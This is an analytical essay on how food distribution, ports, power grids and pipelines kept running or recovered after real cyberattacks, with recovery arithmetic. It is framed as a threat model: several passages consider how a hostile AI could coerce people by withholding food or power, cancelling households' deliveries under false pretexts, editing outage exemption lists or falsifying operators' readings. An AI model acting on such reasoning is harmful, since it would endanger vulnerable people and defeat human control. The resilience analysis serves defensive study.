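In France, attackers disrupted the refrigeration in hundreds of supermarkets on the night of 11 to 12 October 2026. Some units went into defrost mode and others heated up sharply. The temperature reportedly reached 50 °C in at least one store (Lazzaroni, 2026, *Intermarché et Super U*). Staff threw away meat, dairy and frozen food, and worked with refrigeration engineers to restore the cooling.

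Counts of the affected stores ranged from about 380 to 500, and the economy minister, Roland Lescure, spoke of as many as 700, according to Yaktu's *Une cyberattaque dérègle le froid de centaines de supermarchés français* (2026). The lowest figure matches the sum of two early counts. Le Monde Informatique's *Une cyberattaque perturbe les installations frigorifiques de centaines de supermarchés* reported 300 stores at Intermarché and its sister chain Netto, and the retail group Coopérative U counted 80 of its own. Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Monoprix also lost food. Only a minority of the 80 U stores had to destroy any, so the counts of affected stores overstate how many lost food.

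Attackers disrupted all of these competing chains in one night. The chains may have shared a type of refrigeration equipment or a remote-control service, which would make their shops less independent than their market shares suggest. Euronews' *Inquiétude face à la série de cyberattaques contre des supermarchés en France* (2026) also reported attacks on supermarkets in Belgium and the Netherlands.

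Losing the ordering system reduces m, the share of normal deliveries that still arrive, but the food already in the shop stays edible. Losing refrigeration also reduces B, the stock itself, so the shelves empty sooner. At 40% of normal deliveries, a five-day stock lasts about eight days (5 / 0.6). If two days' worth spoils overnight, the remaining three days' worth lasts only five days (3 / 0.6), and the shop may have to refuse new chilled deliveries until the refrigeration is repaired.

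### Restoring data and replacing machines

The Israeli plant's engineers rebuilt its refrigeration system in less than a week, while Asahi needed two months to bring back electronic ordering. Restoring data can therefore take longer than replacing a machine. But Asahi had to check the computers of a national company, which was a larger job than rebuilding one refrigeration system.

Asahi had backups, as JBS did, but its specialists first had to establish how the intruder got in and confirm that each backup was safe, then rebuild and test the servers. They restored systems in stages to avoid reconnecting an infected one. Tetsutaro Uehara, a professor of information technology at Ritsumeikan University, told Insurance Journal that a mix of old systems from past acquisitions had slowed the recovery. Asahi was still merging those systems when it was attacked.

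How far the intruders got explains JBS's much faster recovery better than the ransom does. JBS said the intruders never reached its core systems, while Asahi's intruder took over accounts in the main data centre. Asahi had paid nothing by late November, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (2025), and JBS paid only after most of its plants were running.

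Damaged machinery becomes a much bigger problem when many sites need repairs at once. Once specialists have a clean copy of a program and a tested way to install it, they can use both at every site. Each broken compressor needs its own replacement and people to fit it. If N plants need repairs that take one team d days each, and k teams are available, the work takes about

N × d / k days.

If 100 plants were damaged and 20 teams each took five days to repair one, the last plant would reopen after 25 days, even if every part was in stock. It would take longer if the parts had to come from a factory abroad, or from one that the same attack had stopped.

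Paper is also less help when machines fail. Asahi's clerks could replace an ordering system with telephones and fax machines, but paperwork cannot replace the refrigeration in a meat warehouse. Staff could move some of the meat to another cold store or hire refrigerated lorries, as long as nearby companies did not need the same ones.

Wrecking machinery has a serious drawback for an AI seeking obedience, though, because the damage can't be undone as a reward. The AI could release a factory's blocked orders once its managers complied, but it couldn't restore a ruined compressor that way. Destruction would better suit an AI trying to make a threat believable, or simply to do harm, than one trying to ration food for years.

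### Why these recoveries may be unusually good

The published cases could make recovery look faster or slower than it usually is. JBS and Asahi could afford outside specialists and weeks of lost sales. A small dairy with one part-time technician might take longer to recover, or close, without anyone publishing a timeline. But a small dairy might also recover quickly, because its computers may be simpler and its manager may be able to phone every customer, and quick recoveries attract little attention.

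The evidence on JBS has another selection problem. The House committee chose to investigate companies that had paid ransoms of several million dollars, so its findings leave out firms that refused to pay and firms too poor for attackers to demand that much.

The criminals' motives probably matter more. REvil told JBS that it was "in business, not in war", and offered the company advice on protecting its network and a discount for paying quickly. The group wanted JBS to recover after paying, because otherwise future victims would be less willing to pay. Asahi's attacker had ten days inside the company's network, which an intruder seeking lasting control might have used to alter the backups.

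Profero attributed the Israeli attack to a state-directed group rather than to criminals seeking a ransom. But Help Net Security describes no further sabotage during the repair, so engineers needed most of a week when nobody was damaging the new compressors.

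## How warehouses, ports and shops run without their IT

Asahi's clerks kept beer moving partly because the breweries cut their product range. A grocery warehouse has less freedom to do this. It may hold 20,000 products, and each shop it serves orders several hundred of them every day, a few cases of each.

### What disappears with the warehouse software

When a pallet of yoghurt arrives, the warehouse management system chooses an empty slot and records the place, the quantity and the use-by date. Many warehouses save space by letting any product go in any slot, so only the database shows where the yoghurt is. When shops order, the software turns their orders into pick lists showing each worker which aisles to visit and how many cases to take. It then works out which pallets go on which lorry, with the last shop's goods loaded first, and sends an invoice after the lorry leaves.

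A food wholesaler that loses its invoices can still supply shops, but it runs short of cash some weeks later. If it loses its records of where stock is stored, work stops within the hour because nobody can find the food in the building.

Staff can rebuild the record of where goods are stored by walking the aisles with clipboards and copying what they find onto whiteboards. If 20 people each check 60 pallet slots an hour, they can cover a 10,000-slot warehouse in a little over eight hours, or one shift. Someone then has to update the list every time a case is taken. Where robots fetch the goods, people may not be able to reach the shelves. A paper manifest replaces the loading plan and travels with the lorry. The shop signs it, and staff turn the signed copy into an invoice when the computers return.

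Electronic ordering is harder to replace. A shop manager can telephone an order in, but if each product takes ten seconds to read out and write down, an order of 500 products takes nearly an hour and a half. One clerk could serve five or six shops in a shift, and a warehouse supplying 200 shops would need about 35 clerks. The alternative is a standing order, where the warehouse sends each shop the same goods as in an earlier week.

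### Four outages

| | What failed | Share of normal volume kept | Time to recover | Who went short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | Nearly all the computers of a container line and its port terminals | About 80%, by its chairman's account | 10 days | Importers with cargo stuck at terminals |
| Blue Yonder, November 2024 | Warehouse and staffing software that many chains rented | No overall figure; about 60% for some Morrisons products | A few days to three weeks, depending on the customer | Morrisons shoppers |
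| United Natural Foods, June 2025 | Ordering, shipping and invoicing at a grocery wholesaler | Nearly 80%, estimated from lost sales | 21 days | Whole Foods and independent grocers |
| Ahold Delhaize, October 2026 | Shop ordering in Belgium, distribution centres in the Netherlands, online sales in both and in the US | No figure published | 4 days for Dutch shop deliveries, 17 for Dutch home delivery | Dutch shoppers wanting fresh food; people who rely on home delivery |

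The shares in the table come from different kinds of measurement, so the two figures near 80% don't establish a general rule.

### Ports: Maersk and DP World

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost its computers on 27 June 2017 to NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data beyond recovery. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military for the attack, which was aimed at Ukraine. Maersk employees worked from private phones and email accounts and taped paper to containers. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told a panel at Davos in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volumes had dropped by only 20% during that time.

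Snabe's 80% probably makes the manual work look more effective than it was. A container can spend weeks at sea, so much of what Maersk delivered in those ten days was cargo it had booked and loaded while its computers still worked. Staff had to get it off the ship and out of the gate, which is much easier than filling the next ship. The rebuild also depended on luck. Maersk needed a clean copy of the directory that lists its users and what each may do, and found one on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

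DP World, which handles about 40% of Australia's container trade, initially coped worse with a smaller problem. It noticed an intruder on 10 November 2023 and disconnected its terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle from the internet. Cranes could still unload ships, but lorries couldn't collect or deliver containers, because the gate systems match each lorry to a booking and a container. The terminals reopened after three days with about 30,000 containers waiting, and clearing them took another week.

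DP World kept almost nothing moving through its gates, while Maersk kept much of its business going. One likely reason is that DP World expected its systems back within days and judged it cheaper to wait. Maersk could not expect such a quick recovery. Terminals are also hard to run on paper. Each container has its number painted on the side, but containers are stacked several high, and a crew without the computer's map of the yard may have to move four to reach the one it needs.

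This difficulty affects imported medicines and packaged food but not bulk grain. An intruder who controlled the gate software could turn away one importer's lorries and admit all the others. For a day or two, the drivers would mistake this for a booking error.

### When one supplier serves many shops

Blue Yonder, an American company, sells software for running warehouses and scheduling staff. On 21 November 2024, ransomware hit the servers that run this software for its customers. Starbucks managers had to record baristas' hours by hand. The British supermarket Sainsbury's switched to contingency plans and recovered within days. Its rival Morrisons used a backup process for its fresh food warehouses but still had gaps on its shelves. The trade press reported that availability of some products was about 60% of normal. Morrisons later blamed the outage for part of its weak Christmas trading.

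One intrusion at Blue Yonder, a software supplier, affected both Sainsbury's and Morrisons, though nobody had attacked the chains themselves. Blue Yonder's customers couldn't repair the broken servers because they didn't own them. Better planning may explain why Sainsbury's fared better than Morrisons, or Morrisons may just have used Blue Yonder for more of its work. Neither company published enough to tell which.

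United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main wholesaler to Whole Foods, found an intruder on 5 June 2025 and shut down its network. It restored electronic ordering and invoicing by 26 June. The company told investors that the attack would cost it $350 million to $400 million in sales, which makes it possible to put real numbers into the buffer stock formula. UNFI sells about $31 billion of goods a year, or $85 million a day, so the loss comes to

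350 / 85 ≈ 4.1 days of sales, up to 400 / 85 ≈ 4.7 days.

That is a shortfall of 20 to 22% over 21 days, so m, the share of normal flow that still arrived, was about 0.79. A shop with five days of stock would last 5 / 0.21, or about 24 days, which is slightly longer than the outage. Two days' stock of bread or milk would last 2 / 0.21, or about nine and a half days.

But shoppers were finding empty shelves at Whole Foods within the first week, so the flow must have been much lower than the 79% average at the start and recovered later. If UNFI shipped nothing for the first two days, a shop with two days of milk would be out on the third morning, whatever the average. An average m taken from a company's accounts therefore overstates how well the supply of fresh food holds up. It may also understate the total supply reaching shoppers, since some of UNFI's lost sales went to other wholesalers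 whose food reached the same shelves.

### One attack, two countries

The attack on Ahold Delhaize allows a better comparison because it hit sister chains on the same day and they coped very differently. The Dutch-Belgian group owns Albert Heijn (the largest supermarket chain in the Netherlands), Delhaize in Belgium, and five chains on the American East Coast. The disruption began on Sunday 11 October 2026.

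As at JBS and Asahi, the defenders caused some of the disruption. *Albert Heijn begins restocking as hack traced to foreign servers* (Gore-Langton, 2026) cites the Dutch broadcaster NOS, whose security-industry sources believed that Albert Heijn's staff had switched systems off as suspicious traffic came in. Servers belonging to the group's American arm may have been involved. If so, the chains' shared network could have helped the attack spread across the Atlantic. Ahold Delhaize confirmed on 19 October that outsiders had acted maliciously, but *Ahold Delhaize confirms 'malicious actions' behind cyber outages affecting grocery brands* (Martin, 2026) reports that it wouldn't describe the attack or say whether anyone had demanded a ransom.

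When logistics systems went down in the Netherlands, work stopped completely on Monday at some of Albert Heijn's six distribution centres there. Reporters from the trade paper Distrifood visited shops across the country and found that they were getting little or no freight. Distrifood's *Niet te missen* (2026) describes large gaps in fruit, vegetables and fresh dairy, with big differences between shops.

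The shops stayed open and could still sell what they had. Their electronic shelf labels were stuck on the previous week's promotions, so the price at the till might differ from the one on the shelf, according to The Brussels Times' *Delhaize and Albert Heijn hit by IT incident affecting customer service* (2026).

Delhaize's Belgian shops lost their ordering system, so the company sent each shop deliveries based on its order volumes from recent weeks. The Brussels Times' *Delhaize supply chain still disrupted following cyberattack* (2026) reported on 14 October that the arrangement was in its third day. Roel Dekelver, a company spokesman, said that a check with the shops had found the shelves well stocked and that customers were unlikely to notice much difference.

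Dekelver had an obvious reason to be reassuring, and no reporter seems to have toured Delhaize's Belgian shops as Distrifood toured Albert Heijn's. Company statements that week could be too optimistic. Albert Heijn told the broadcaster VRT that the effect on its Belgian shops, which are supplied from a Dutch distribution centre in Tilburg, was limited, but a press photographer found empty shelves in the Ghent shop on Wednesday. Still, if Delhaize's shelves had also emptied, somebody would probably have photographed them.

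The Belgian method worked because the warehouses could still send out goods. Delhaize had to replace the shops' new orders, and last month's were good enough. Albert Heijn's centres had stopped, and old orders couldn't get lorries loaded when nobody in the warehouse knew where anything was. The two cases suggest that ordering is much easier to replace than picking.

IO+'s *Cyberattacks on food logistics* (2026) argues that companies need a simple analogue way of working when their IT fails, and that this would keep shelves from emptying. Evidence from Belgium supports the claim for ordering, but it is still unproven for a large distribution centre.

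### Why old orders are a good guide, for a while

Standing orders cope well with the random ups and downs in a shop's sales, but they work badly when sales shift for a reason such as weather or a holiday.

Take a shop that sells 100 cases of a product a day on average, holds two days' stock (200 cases) and gets 100 a day by standing order. Say sales typically miss the average by 20 cases in either direction, and that one day's miss has nothing to do with the next. Good and bad days partly cancel, so after n days the stock is typically off by

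20 × √n cases.

Now suppose instead that demand rises by 20% and stays there. Nothing cancels, and the stock is short by

20 × n cases.

After one day, the random error and the error from the shift in demand are both 20 cases. After five days, the random error is about 45 cases, while the shift has used up 100 cases, half the stock. By day ten, the random error is 63 cases, and the shop with the shift has sold out. If demand falls by 20% instead, a surplus builds up in the back room at the same rate, and lettuce spoils there, though tins keep.

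Delhaize relied on old orders for about five days in mid-October, with no big holiday near. On these figures, a shop would have got through even a 20% jump in demand. Delhaize's success is good evidence that standing orders work for a working week, but little evidence that they would work for a month. The first week of December would have been a harder test, because Belgian children expect chocolate from Saint Nicholas then.

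Promotions make old orders a less accurate guide to what shops need. If beer was on offer three weeks ago, the old orders include too much beer and too little of whatever is on offer now. Delhaize's personalised weekly discounts were unavailable during the outage, which annoyed loyal customers but may have made their shopping easier to predict.

A shortage at one chain also shifts demand to its rivals. Some Albert Heijn customers in Ghent presumably went to a Delhaize instead. If the public had panicked, recent orders would have been too low to meet demand at every shop at once.

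Telephone calls can fix most of this with little staff time. If the warehouse sends each shop its standing order and the manager rings in only the 20 products whose quantities are badly wrong, the call takes about three and a half minutes instead of nearly an hour and a half. One clerk could then handle well over a hundred shops in a shift. The company needs a copy of recent orders that it can read with the main system switched off, which Delhaize evidently had.

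### How the outage ended

Albert Heijn had several distribution centres working again by Tuesday 13 October and added extra deliveries. It sent out long-life goods before fresh ones, although the fresh shelves had the worst gaps. Nieuws.nl's *Albert Heijn* (2026) reported that a shop in Vlaardingen still had no lemons or cauliflowers on Thursday morning, though staff were filling other fresh shelves. The Brussels Times' *Albert Heijn shops resume regular services after major disruptions* (2026) reports that shop deliveries fully resumed that day.

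Belgian shops began placing their own orders again on Friday through an older system while the usual one stayed offline, according to The Brussels Times' *Delhaize resumes online orders after cyberattack* (2026). Companies often get rid of their older systems, which leaves them without this fallback.

Online sales took longest to recover. The American websites and apps were working again by 21 October (Van Rompaey, 2026, *Ahold Delhaize's U.S. websites are also back online*). Dutch home delivery came back last, and *Boodschappenbezorging Albert Heijn terug op normaal niveau* (Dagblad010, 2026) gives the dates.

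| Service | Working again | Days after 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Heijn: deliveries to shops | 15 October | 4 |
| Delhaize: shops order for themselves, on an older system | 16 October | 5 |
| Delhaize: online orders | 17 October | 6 |
| Five US chains: websites and apps | By 21 October | 10 |
| Albert Heijn: home delivery at a third of capacity | 23 October | 12 |
| Albert Heijn: home delivery at normal capacity | 28 October | 17 |

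Early in November, Ahold Delhaize's chief executive, Frans Muller, said the company had contained most of the disruption within two weeks and was still working to fully restore normal operations. The group expected to lose €200 million to €250 million in sales and €75 million to €100 million in operating profit, according to *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The group sells about €90 billion of goods a year, so the lost sales equal roughly one day's sales across the whole group.

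The lost profit was nearly 40% of the lost sales, although the company normally keeps about 4% of its sales as operating profit. Wages and rent don't fall when a shop sells less, and the group presumably also paid for extra lorries, spoiled food and compensation.

### Home delivery

Housebound customers had the hardest time. *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium* (Martin, 2026) quotes a complaint from a Stop & Shop customer who couldn't leave home and could get no information about a delivery due on Thursday. People who could walk or drive to the chain's stores were shopping as usual.

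A standing order doesn't suit home delivery. A shop serves thousands of people, so its total demand stays fairly steady even though each person's basket changes. One family may buy nappies one week and none the next. The company would also need each customer's address, time slot and payment details, which are stored in the systems it has just disconnected.

Three of Ahold Delhaize's American chains (Food Lion, Giant Food and The GIANT Company) told customers to use Instacart, DoorDash or Uber Eats, according to DysruptionHub's *Ahold Delhaize cyber incident disrupts grocery orders across the East Coast* (2026). These services typically send a person into the shop to collect the goods, so they could work while the chain's own website was down. This was a sensible workaround, but it still relied on another company's software, as pharmacies did when they replaced Change Healthcare with a rival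 switch.

Home delivery is also the part of the grocery trade closest to rationing by name, because its systems list individual households, while a supermarket's warehouse systems list only shops. An intruder in the delivery system could cancel one family's order every week and blame a payment error. Most families would go to the shop instead. A person who can't would need help from a neighbour or a volunteer with a list, and would get it only if someone noticed that the deliveries had stopped.

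### Remote shops with no rival nearby

For most shoppers, the best fallback in all these outages was a different supermarket. But the Co-op, a British chain with about 2,300 food shops, has branches on Scottish islands that have no other supermarket. Hackers broke into its network in April 2025, and the company shut down systems to prevent further damage. Shelves went bare on Skye, Islay and the Western Isles, among other places. The ordering system came back in mid-May, after about two weeks, but the shelves took longer to refill.

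The Co-op dealt with the islands by sending them more than their share. It announced that 12 of its most remote "lifeline" shops would get three times the available volume and another 20 would get double. If all shops were the same size, the extra goods would amount to

12 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 44 shops' worth,

or about 2% of what went to all 2,300. The remote shops are probably smaller than average, so the true cost to everyone else was lower still. Protecting the people with no alternative was cheap, provided that somebody at head office knew which shops they depended on and had the authority to favour them.

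The same arithmetic would help a hostile AI, because withholding food from those 32 shops would cut total deliveries by only about 1%. But the islanders would notice at once and could phone other wholesalers, and any that were willing could send a lorry by ferry. An AI would have to control several wholesalers or the ferry bookings to keep an island short of food for long.

### What paper does well and badly

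The time a clerk needs to write out orders by hand depends far more on the number of items listed than on their total weight. At ten seconds an item, a clerk can list 360 an hour. That covers nearly 300 tonnes of flour if each item is a full 800-kilogram pallet, but only about seven households' weekly shopping at 50 items each.

Manual work should restore supplies of bulk goods such as flour, rice, sugar, tinned food, bottled water and animal feed first and most fully. A warehouse can send the same pallets to the same shops every week, and a mistake only leaves one shop with too much of one product. People would have a less varied diet than they are used to, but it would keep them alive. Staff would spend much less time searching for stock if each of these products had a fixed place near the loading doors.

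A clerk can order milk as easily as beans, but fresh food is still difficult because shops hold so little of it that a two-day delay empties the fridge, and any surplus spoils. Restarting also takes time, and Distrifood compared the aftermath at Albert Heijn to a motorway pile-up. Farms keep producing during a cyberattack, so dairies and growers have goods ready while the distribution centre is still sorting out the previous days' deliveries, and the new lorries queue behind the old ones.

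A standing order would give an intruder fairly few ways to disrupt the recovery, because the next day's delivery doesn't need a computer's approval. But it relies on the old orders being accurate. If an intruder had quietly altered them for weeks before the outage, an island's food could go to a suburb, and the error would last until the island's shop manager phoned the warehouse and convinced someone there that the printout was wrong.

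## How power grids and pipelines were restored by hand

Generation on a power grid has to match use from second to second, so operators can't correct mistakes later, as a warehouse can when it sends out last month's orders and fixes errors by telephone. If power stations produce too little, their generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value, which in Europe is 50 hertz (cycles a second). Operators in a national control room watch the frequency and adjust generation to hold it steady.

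Distribution companies have their own control rooms for the local wires. Their operators work through substations, which contain breakers (heavy switches that connect and disconnect lines) and transformers that change the voltage. Each substation also has protection relays, devices that measure current, voltage or frequency and open a breaker when a reading passes a set limit. Relays act without instruction from the control room because people are too slow. According to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025), on the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal that April, the grid's frequency fell from 49.48 to 48.00 hertz in 1.8 seconds. Automatic equipment disconnected pumping stations first, then customers in stages, and the frequency passed the last of six thresholds before anyone in a control room could have responded.

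### How finely a grid can cut people off

| What someone opens | Who loses power |
|---|---|
| Breakers on the high-voltage lines into a region | Hundreds of thousands of people or more |
| All the breakers at a local substation | Thousands of customers |
| The breaker on one feeder, a line from a substation to a group of streets | Usually hundreds to a few thousand customers |
| The switch in one electricity meter | One household |

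Utilities already cut supply selectively by feeder. When generation falls short, they switch off groups of feeders in turn, usually for a few hours each. If the shortage is a share s of demand and feeders carrying a share e are exempt because they serve hospitals or other vital sites, each of the rest is off for

24 × s / (1 − e) hours a day.

If supply falls 10% short and 40% of demand is exempt from cuts, rotating outages leave each remaining customer without power for four hours a day. With a 25% shortage and 75% exempt, they have no power for all 24 hours, so the outages no longer rotate. Something like this happened in Texas in February 2021, when the grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW, about a quarter of demand. Some homes lost power for days, while others that shared a feeder with a hospital kept it.

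An intruder who could edit the list of feeders exempt from power cuts could keep a district dark and blame the shortage, but punishing a single household would require a remote disconnect or a technician willing to visit.

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control software of three Ukrainian distribution companies and remotely opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were off for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. Kyivoblenergo first counted about 80,000 affected customers.

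Unlike the criminals who hit JBS and Asahi, the intruders wanted to slow the recovery for its own sake, and they had prepared ways to do so. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on interviews with staff, says they erased computers, disabled the devices that link control rooms to substations, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of fake calls tied up one company's call centre, so customers couldn't report outages.

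After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, electricity came back within hours because crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, also describes manual work on site, but it attributes the outage to destructive malware. E-ISAC and SANS argue more convincingly that attackers caused it by operating the power companies' own controls, since neither of the malicious programs found there could have caused it alone. This matters for repair because a breaker opened that way still works, and a crew can close it without first understanding the malware.

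The damaged equipment took far longer to replace. Two months later, all three companies were still running what CISA called "constrained operations". Without remote control, a person has to go to the substation for every switching job. Keeping one worker at each of Kyivoblenergo's 30 affected substations day and night would take

30 × 168 hours a week / 40 hours each = 126 full-time workers.

A company can save on staff by sending crews only when something needs switching, but then every fault lasts at least as long as it takes a crew to drive to the site.

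The second attack, on 17 December 2016, caused a shorter outage. It cut off a single high-voltage substation near Kyiv and about 200 MW of supply, roughly a fifth of what the city was using that night. Staff switched to manual control and restored power in a little over an hour. This time a program sent the commands to the breakers. The security firm Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protection relays, so that crews who hurried to reconnect the lines might damage the equipment. If Dragos is right, the attackers expected people to restore power by hand and meant to make that dangerous.

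### Why Spain took longer with its controls intact

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how long a whole grid takes to restart when nobody has damaged its control systems or is trying to stop the restart. The Spanish government's investigators ruled out an attack, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025).

On 28 April 2025, the voltage in Spain rose too fast, which made generators disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, found no single cause. The automatic cuts to customers' power worked, but they could not stop a collapse that excess voltage had started. Digital Substation reports that both mainland grids lost their entire load, 25,638 MW in Spain and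 5,900 MW in Portugal.

Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. Operators therefore began with the lines from France and Morocco and with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, which is called a black start. Around each source they built a small separate grid, called an island, adding generation and customers in steps to keep supply equal to demand. Then they connected the islands. The times below come from the government's report and from Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

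| Time | Progress in Spain |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | All supply lost |
| 12:43 or 12:44 | A substation near the French border is live again |
| 13:07 | First customers reconnected (31 MW) |
| 14:34 | The supply from Morocco trips, and the southern island has to restart |
| 15:14 | First thermal power unit connected |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join the main islands |
| 22:30 or 23:32 | About half of demand restored |
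| 04:00 | All high-voltage substations live |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of demand restored |

The government's report gives two different times for when half of demand had been reconnected, and doesn't explain the difference. By either time, it took at least ten hours. The first 31 MW, restored more than half an hour after the collapse, was about 0.12% of what Spain had lost.

However, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the expert report, lists failed black starts in Galicia, Andalusia and four other areas, which then had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephones failed at distribution companies and power stations, though the national operators could still talk to each other. Portugal got its first power from Spain at 18:36 and had fully restored its grid at 00:22.

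Crews in Ukraine restored supply in a few hours even though their control systems were wrecked, while Spain needed most of a day with working ones. The extent of the blackouts explains the difference better than the state of the computers. The grid around the Ukrainian substations was still running, so crews could restore supply by closing breakers, whereas Spain also had to restart its power stations.

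An AI trying to control people through electricity could cut power to particular districts, but a crew can undo those cuts with one visit. A national blackout takes much longer to repair, but the AI couldn't use it to target particular districts.

### What Poland lost in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and a cold spell, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce both heat and electricity, but no customer lost heat or electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber-response teams, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

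At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked the equipment that let distribution companies monitor and control the sites remotely. The turbines and panels kept generating power. CERT Polska thinks the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation too, but calculates that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid. At the larger heat plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to erase the plant's data.

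The attackers stopped machinery at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they halted the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system at about 7 a.m. and locked them with a password. Staff started the recovery at about 7:30 by resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. The only supply lost was the plant's own electricity output, which was briefly interrupted.

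The intruder was still in the network until about 10:10, so people were repairing the plant for more than two and a half hours while the intruder had access. This is the closest case here to a recovery that an attacker actively resists. It is still weak evidence about such a recovery, because the intruder seems to have spent the end of that time checking the damage and destroying traces, and there is no reported attempt to stop the controllers a second time.

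The quick reset also erased the controllers' logs, which might have shown exactly what the intruder had done. Contractors were working at the plant that day, and managers at first blamed the stoppage on an engineer's mistake. CERT Polska took more than three months to establish that the intruder had come in from a separate business, a wind farm, over a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with both sites.

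### Why Colonial stopped a working pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel about 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and supplies around 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Early on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the business network. Staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55 a.m. and finished within 15 minutes.

Colonial's pumps and valves still worked. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators that the company shut down the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading to the systems that ran it. CNN reported at the time that managers also feared they could not bill customers correctly. Both explanations are plausible. Colonial moves other companies' fuel in batches, one after another through the same pipe, so it could have lost track of whose fuel was where if it had kept pumping without its business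 records.

Colonial's workers operated one line, from North Carolina to Maryland, under manual control for as long as the fuel already stored along it lasted, and some short branch lines stayed open. By 11 May the company had delivered about 967,000 barrels since the shutdown, roughly a tenth of what it would have moved at its normal rate of 2.5 million barrels a day. Colonial had also paid a ransom of $4.4 million. It restarted the pipeline on the afternoon of 12 May, about five and a half days after stopping it, and was back to normal by 15 May.

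Filling stations ran out sooner than the stoppage alone can explain. Suppose they held three days' fuel. Other routes supplied 55% of the East Coast's needs and Colonial managed a tenth of its 45%, so m, the share of normal flow that still arrived, was about 0.6. At normal demand the stock would have lasted

3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 days,

which is longer than the shutdown. But GasBuddy, a fuel-price app, estimated that on 10 May drivers in five south-eastern states bought 40% more than a week earlier. At that rate the same stock lasts

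3 / (1.4 − 0.6) = 3.75 days.

The real figures varied, and the south-east depends more on Colonial than the coast as a whole does. Still, around 70% of North Carolina's stations ran out of petrol, and without panic buying they would probably have narrowly avoided it. Some stations in Florida ran out too, although the state gets most of its fuel by sea. Much of the missing petrol was in the tanks of the drivers who had queued first. An AI could cause this kind of shortage by spreading a convincing rumour, but it couldn't choose who ended up with the fuel.

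### When the screens are wrong

In all these cases people knew quickly that something had stopped, even if the Polish managers misjudged why. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued by the FBI, CISA and NSA in April and updated in July, warns of tampering that hides the fault. At water, energy and local government sites, attackers had reprogrammed small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps, and had altered the values on operators' screens. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site the altered program kept its normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

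The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases", so the damage so far is modest. In an earlier campaign, from November 2023, a related group compromised at least 75 devices.

False readings are harder to work around than a blackout because manual work starts only when somebody notices a problem. Suppose a town's water tower holds enough for 12 hours and the pump that fills it stops. If an alarm sounds when the tower is 70% full, staff have more than eight hours to repair the pump or start another. If the screen keeps showing a full tower, they don't find out until the taps run dry, when there is no stored water left to supply the town during the repair.

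A skilled operator who acts on a false reading may make things worse, for example by closing a valve to relieve pressure that doesn't exist. Once operators find one false reading, they can no longer trust the others. If a plant has 200 readings and a worker with a portable gauge can check one every three minutes, a full round takes ten hours, and the early results are out of date by the end.

Operators have some defences against this. Many tanks and pipes have a mechanical gauge that an intruder can't alter remotely. Readings in an electricity network must also be consistent with each other, because the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out plus small losses. Grid control rooms run software that looks for inconsistent readings, so an intruder would have to falsify many readings consistently or tamper with that software as well. Small waterworks seldom have such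 software. For one common make of controller, the agencies advise turning a physical switch on the device to its "run" position, which prevents anyone from changing the program remotely.

### Do newer grids keep the manual option?

The Ukrainian recoveries depended on breakers that a person could close by hand on site, and on having enough crews who knew where each breaker was and what it fed. If each visit takes an hour, including the drive, ten crews can get to 30 substations in three hours, but they need 30 hours for 300. A country that has halved its field staff since it installed remote control would take twice as long, even if every breaker can still be closed by hand.

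Automation had also made the attack possible. E-ISAC and SANS point out that the three companies were attractive targets because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely. The attack would not have worked on a substation with only hand-operated switches, though its customers would have waited longer for power to return after ordinary storms.

New sites tend to be built for remote control. The substations that connect Polish wind and solar farms to the grid normally have no staff, according to CERT Polska. The lack of staff did little harm in December 2025, when the farms could be left running. It would matter more during a restart, when operators need to raise and lower output to keep a small island (a section of the grid running on its own) stable. Rooftop solar is harder to manage, since grid operators mostly can't see or control it. Power Magazine lists uncontrollable renewable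 generation among the reasons that islands in the Spanish grid were difficult to keep stable. Older hydroelectric plants are better suited to restarting a grid, but the failed black starts suggest that even their operators need regular practice.

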